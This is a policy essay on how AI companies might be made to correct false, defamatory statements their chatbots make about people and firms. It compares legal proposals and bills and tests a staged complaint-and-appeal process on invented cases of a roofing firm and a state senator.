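The argument has four factual premises: AI companies can't prevent every false claim in advance, the affected party can't see or change the answers, the company can change them, and a company that has received a specific complaint knows about the problem. It also needs the moral premise that anyone who knows they are harming someone with a falsehood and can easily stop should do so.

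Some critics agree that errors are inevitable but think a duty to act on complaints is too weak. They argue that a manufacturer whose ladders sometimes collapse can't just wait for injured customers to write in. This is a good reason to require care before release as well, but not to make companies pay for every false sentence. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) warns that strict liability could shut down a promising industry. Better accuracy won't make the duty unnecessary either. The paper points out that as systems improve, the remaining errors will surprise users more, despite any warnings.

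Affected parties can question the assistant themselves, or publish a rebuttal that search-based answers may pick up. But their own questions show them only a few of the possible answers, and a rebuttal can alert people who had never heard the accusation. A politician with a press office is in a much stronger position, because they can influence what a search finds.

Eugene Volokh argues in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the law need only require AI companies to take reasonable steps to block harmful sentences. Companies can object that they have no precise way to change an answer, and he accepts that a filter will block some harmless sentences and miss some harmful ones. But most people who look someone up want accurate information and won't try to get round a filter. He would also make the company prove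 that blocking is impractical, and he thinks a system that does well on the bar exam can probably check whether a sentence links a name to an embezzlement conviction.

A company doesn't know that a claim is false just because someone complains, since the complainant may be lying. But the complaint shows the company which claim to check and where to look. Volokh compares this with a 1989 Supreme Court case in which a newspaper had access to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused, but nobody there listened to them. The court held that deliberately avoiding the truth could amount to actual malice. A company that doesn't open its complaints is in a similar position.

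The moral premise is more controversial, because American law has rejected it for social media platforms, which can leave up a post they know is false. In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh himself writes that perhaps the best argument for protecting AI companies is that an AI answer is a useful "first stab" at research. That is a good reason to tolerate errors nobody has reported, but not to give the next user an answer the company knows is wrong. Unlike a platform, an AI company would also be repeating its own system's words.

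Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, makes the moral case for this duty with an example of two reporters who confuse a teacher with a namesake accused of mistreating a pupil. The teacher leaves both of them voicemails proving the mistake. One reporter listens before publishing but publishes anyway, while the other listens afterwards and leaves the story online. Volokh sees no reason to hold only the first liable, since the harm is the same and both now know the truth. His argument concerns human publishers, but it applies at least as well to a company whose system generates the falsehood again for each user.

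Volokh proposes only a duty to stop spreading the falsehood. He expressly leaves out a duty to publish a retraction, because American courts have generally rejected one. A duty to tell earlier readers that an answer was false therefore needs a separate justification. Volokh mentions one in passing, which is that people who put someone in danger can acquire a duty to help even if they were not at fault.

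### What the proposals would do for one firm

Ostrow Roofing, an invented firm in Utah with six employees, is a useful test of the main proposals. Suppose an AI assistant tells a school that the state prosecuted the firm after a worker fell from a roof, and the school hires another roofer. The state actually prosecuted Ostrow Construction, an unrelated company.

Volokh's "notice-and-blocking" proposal would require an AI company, after a complaint, to filter out claims it knew to be false. If it let them continue, it would be acting with actual malice. It would not have to investigate when an answer accurately reports a credible source that the complainant disputes. But an affected party could enforce these duties only by suing.

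The media law scholar Nina Brown argues that libel law requires a state of mind that a chatbot doesn't have and its developers rarely do. In an article whose introduction appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she suggests using product liability law, either as a separate claim or as a way to measure fault in a libel suit. Courts would then ask whether the company designed its product badly. Margot Kaminski's review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, gives Brown's examples of bad design, which include training on data full of falsehoods and failing to test the system. Kaminski wonders whether the idea would survive recent Supreme Court rulings that require proof of intent before the law can punish speech.

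Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI answers. An AI company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce false speech, and a company that followed agreed best practices would be safe from lawsuits. One such practice might be a procedure for removing persistent errors after notice. Companies would then no longer have a reason to avoid learning about their systems' errors. However, an accusation that appears in one answer out of 200 may not count as persistent, yet it can still reach dozens of customers.

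*AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, sets stricter conditions. The accusation must not be traceable to any source, the user must not have prompted it, and the notice must identify the exact prompt and answer. The affected party must also show actual harm and an unreasonable failure to act. Excluding accusations that the user prompted is sensible, but few affected parties know the exact prompt.

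Another proposal is an AI ombudsman, an independent official who would decide complaints at no charge. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested in 2023 that the UK government explore the idea. An obvious model is Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions bind a bank if the customer accepts them. But that service generally hears only from a firm's own customers, and an AI ombudsman would have to accept complaints from people who had never used the AI system.

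Legislators are mostly concerned with other harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states this year. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes one that would make companies liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. But it requires them to prevent injury "to a user", and Ostrow Roofing is not the user.

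The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and count "financial or reputational injury" as harm. It defines claimants to include companies, but lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue. Leaving companies off the list may be a drafting error, since the bill's headings mention harm to businesses.

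The Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), a bill with an effective date of 6 May 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability for defamation because AI created the statement. Before suing, "an individual" must send written notice that identifies the content, gives its location and explains why it is false. If the publisher removes the content within ten days, the individual can recover only actual damages. The wording fits a fake video better than an AI answer, which has no fixed location. It also leaves unclear whether a firm has to give notice or is subject to the limit on damages.

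| Proposal | What Ostrow Roofing would probably get |
|---|---|
| Volokh's notice-and-blocking | A block after its letter, and a good lawsuit if the company ignored the letter |
| Brown's product liability | Damages even for the first answer, if an expert could show that the design was poor |
| Henderson and colleagues' safe harbour | A fix if the error persists, but no damages from a company that followed best practices |
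| James Madison Institute | Nothing, unless the school supplied its exact question |
| AI ombudsman | A free ruling, if non-customers could complain |
| New Jersey bill | Nothing |
| AI LEAD Act | No clear right to sue, though an attorney general could act |
| Utah bill | An ordinary libel suit in which the company can't blame the AI |

Volokh's proposal and the ombudsman would help the firm most. The ombudsman would cheaply enforce the duty that the proposal defines. None of these proposals would clearly require the company to admit its mistake to the school.

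### Laws that reward a prompt correction

Many American states reduce what a publisher has to pay if it corrects a false statement soon after a request. In California, someone who sues a newspaper can generally recover only proven financial losses unless they demanded a correction and the paper failed to publish one within 21 days. Volokh lists deadlines ranging from 48 hours in Ohio to 30 days in Texas. Some newer bills extend the idea to AI. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, by Ryan, Vance and Boley, describes a Virginia bill on synthetic media that would let a defendant reduce damages by apologising before a lawsuit.

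In England and Wales, a publisher can make an "offer of amends" under the Defamation Act 1996, which is a written offer to publish a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation and costs. If the claimant accepts, the lawsuit ends. A judge sets the compensation if the two sides can't agree, and reduces it to reward the offer, in one early case by half. If the claimant refuses, the offer is a defence, unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory and referred to the claimant.

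The English version suits AI companies better. An AI company usually doesn't know about the first false answer, so it could make an offer and keep the defence. If it ignored a complaint and the false claim kept appearing, it could no longer say it didn't know. The American statutes mostly concern newspapers and broadcasters, and limiting claimants to proven losses would be harsh when they can't find out who read the answer.

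A discount on damages is also worth little to a company that doesn't expect to pay any, though large lawsuits could change that expectation. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $100 million from Google. A law for AI companies could offer the discount only to a company that had stopped its AI from repeating the false claim, messaged the users it could reach, and told the affected party how many there were.

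### A process in stages

The time limits should depend on how much damage a claim can do. The figures below are judgements, although existing law gives a rough range, from 48 hours in Ohio to a month under European data protection law. Volokh's model statute gives publishers 14 days, but an AI company should be able to work faster. It mostly has to check its logs and some web pages, while a journalist may have to find old notes and call sources.

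| Gravity | Examples | Interim measure | Decision | Appeal ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | A crime, professional misconduct, insolvency | 2 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Moderate | A dismissal, a failed inspection | 5 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Minor | A wrong job title or date of birth | None | 30 days | 60 days |

A complainant who can show that something important is imminent, such as MacIsaac's concert, should get an interim decision within a day.

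**Complaint.** One form should cover all the company's products, accept complaints from organisations and ask for the details a good notice needs. The company should save the relevant records immediately. The evidence for these requirements is fairly good, because the gaps in existing forms are easy to see. Companies should also let people report errors about others, as newspapers do, but this is only a judgement.

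**Interim measure.** The company looks for a credible source that supports the claim about this particular person or firm. If it finds one, the claim stays and the AI's answer names the source. If it finds none, it withholds the claim until it decides the complaint. This recommendation is based almost entirely on judgement, because no AI company appears to have published results from temporary blocks.

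At the decision stage, a person reads the source, checks whether it is about the complainant and writes down the reason for the decision in a few sentences. The complainant can see the source and respond before the decision. The evidence is strongest for this stage, because American credit agencies have shown what happens when nobody reads the documents. There is no direct evidence that a week is long enough.

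**Test of the fix.** The company asks its system hundreds of varied questions about the complainant, and some about any namesake, to check that the fix hasn't suppressed true statements. The arithmetic behind the sample size is sound, but the acceptable error rate is a judgement. For serious claims, the company also puts a correction in the chats where the false answer appeared, although nobody seems to have tested how well such corrections work.

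**Appeal.** An outside reviewer decides the appeal at no charge to the complainant, and the ruling binds the company. The experience of European dispute bodies supports both outside review and binding rulings, since platforms often corrected themselves once a case was open but ignored many non-binding rulings. It is a matter of judgement whether short rulings would be good enough for disputes about AI answers.

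**Public figures.** Politicians and celebrities go through the same stages with the same time limits. If a credible source supports the disputed claim, they need stronger evidence than a denial, such as an official record. Volokh suggests that a publisher should have to answer only one request from the same person about the same post every three months. This limit is also a judgement, and it should apply only to complaints the company has rejected, so that people can complain again immediately if a fix fails.

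### The roofing firm

On Monday 1 March 2027, the school tells Dana Ostrow, who owns Ostrow Roofing, why it chose another company and sends her a screenshot. She files a complaint that evening, explaining that the prosecuted company is a different firm with a similar name and giving both registration numbers.

On 2 March an employee finds the answer in the logs. The answer cites a newspaper article that names only Ostrow Construction, so the company blocks the claim about Ostrow Roofing on 3 March. Before switching on the block, the company asks the system 200 questions about Ostrow Roofing, and the accusation appears in 12 of the answers.

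On 5 March a reviewer upholds the complaint because the article names a different company, the registration numbers differ and no other source mentions a prosecution of Ostrow Roofing. On 8 March the system gives 300 new answers, and none contains the accusation. That would be almost impossible if it still made the claim 6% of the time, as it did before. It still reports the real prosecution when a user asks about Ostrow Construction.

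Staff search the logs and find 41 chats with the accusation. Three are about the construction company, so on 9 March the AI company adds a correction to the other 38, including the school's. Dana Ostrow learns the number of chats but not the users' names. In June the AI company reruns the saved questions on a new model, finds the accusation in two answers and fixes the problem before release.

The process has taken eight days, but the school has already signed with the other roofer. The school's message to Ostrow shows that she lost the job because of the answer, and the company can now offer compensation or risk a lawsuit. If the reviewer had rejected Ostrow's complaint on 8 March and she had appealed the next day, the outside reviewer would have ruled by 23 March.

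### The politician

Suppose that Martin Hale, a fictional state senator, complains on the same Monday about an AI system's claim that an ethics commission fined him $4,000 in 2024 for not declaring a gift. The claim is true, but Hale calls it a smear and attaches a statement from his press office.

Misconduct is a serious claim, so the company has two days to look for a source. It finds the commission's published decision, which names Hale and his district. On 8 March it rejects the complaint, links to the decision, and leaves the answer unchanged. Hale appeals the same day, and the outside reviewer agrees with the company on 22 March. The company also refuses to add his denial to its answers, because a public record contradicts it.

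Hale then sends a letter from a character witness, and another a week later. The company doesn't have to reopen the case until June. In September, a court overturns the fine and Hale sends the judgment. Volokh argues that a publisher should have to update a report when a court clears someone, because the ruling matters greatly to the person's reputation and is easy to verify. The company checks the judgment with the court, and its answers now state that the commission fined Hale and that a court overturned the fine. Hale isn't entitled to have the fine left out, though he might prefer that.

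The case would be harder if the only source were a newspaper quoting anonymous officials. The company can't question them, and Volokh would not require it to investigate. The company should attribute the accusation to the newspaper and include Hale's denial, and Hale can take the rest of the dispute to the newspaper.

### Choices that remain open

**Public figures.** Politicians should have the same right to a correction as anyone else, even if they have to prove more to get money. The argument for giving them fewer rights is that they have the means to answer accusations and strong reasons to bury true ones. But voters also suffer when an AI system falsely reports that a politician took a bribe, and correcting that claim costs the company no more than correcting one about a plumber. The American actual-malice rule limits lawsuits against speakers and need not extend to requests for a correction.

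Large companies could overwhelm reviewers with complaints from their lawyers. Charging agents who file many complaints would be a fairer way to prevent this than excluding all companies, which would also exclude Ostrow Roofing, whose six employees depend on its reputation. The Financial Ombudsman Service introduced a similar charge in 2025 for claims management companies and other professional representatives.

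The AI company should pay for reviewing its answers, because it profits from them. A fee for each appeal is the simplest method and would encourage the company to handle complaints properly the first time, but it would also encourage it to accept unfounded ones. If an appeal costs the company $600 and a true sentence about a dishonest roofer earns it nothing, deleting the sentence is cheaper than defending it. An annual levy based on the number of users would avoid this, because accepting a complaint would save no money. The levy would also remove the financial reward for careful decisions, so an outside auditor would need to check samples of both accepted and rejected complaints.

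A start-up with five employees may build an assistant on a larger company's model and have nobody to review complaints. The EU exempts small platforms from its appeal rules for similar reasons. But false answers from a small company's tenant-checking tool could do more harm than those from a general chatbot. Every company should therefore have to stop its product repeating a false claim once it has been notified. Outside appeals could apply only to companies above a certain number of users, and the model's developer could help smaller companies fix errors.

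**Downloadable models.** When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, as Google does with Gemma, it can't add a filter to the copies on other people's computers. Volokh discusses a similar problem with newspaper articles that other sites have copied. He would limit the duty to correct to publishers who can still edit the material, so an author would have to correct her own page but not copies elsewhere.

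If this rule applied to models, whoever offers a model to the public would be responsible. A business that runs a downloaded model in its own chatbot can block a claim about Ostrow Roofing just as a large AI company can. A man who runs the model on his laptop and asks about the firm is the only reader of the answer, but he is responsible for it if he publishes it.

One objection to holding only the business that runs a model responsible is that the developer created the problem, and the business may be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. The AI LEAD Act covers the reverse case by making the business that runs the system liable in the developer's place when a claimant can't reach the developer. Making developers permanently liable for every copy would probably stop them from publishing models for others to run, which researchers and small companies rely on. A more modest duty would require developers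 to test models before release, correct reported errors in later versions and pass serious complaints on to businesses known to use the model. Developers shouldn't publish a list of corrections, because it would spread false accusations against named people further.
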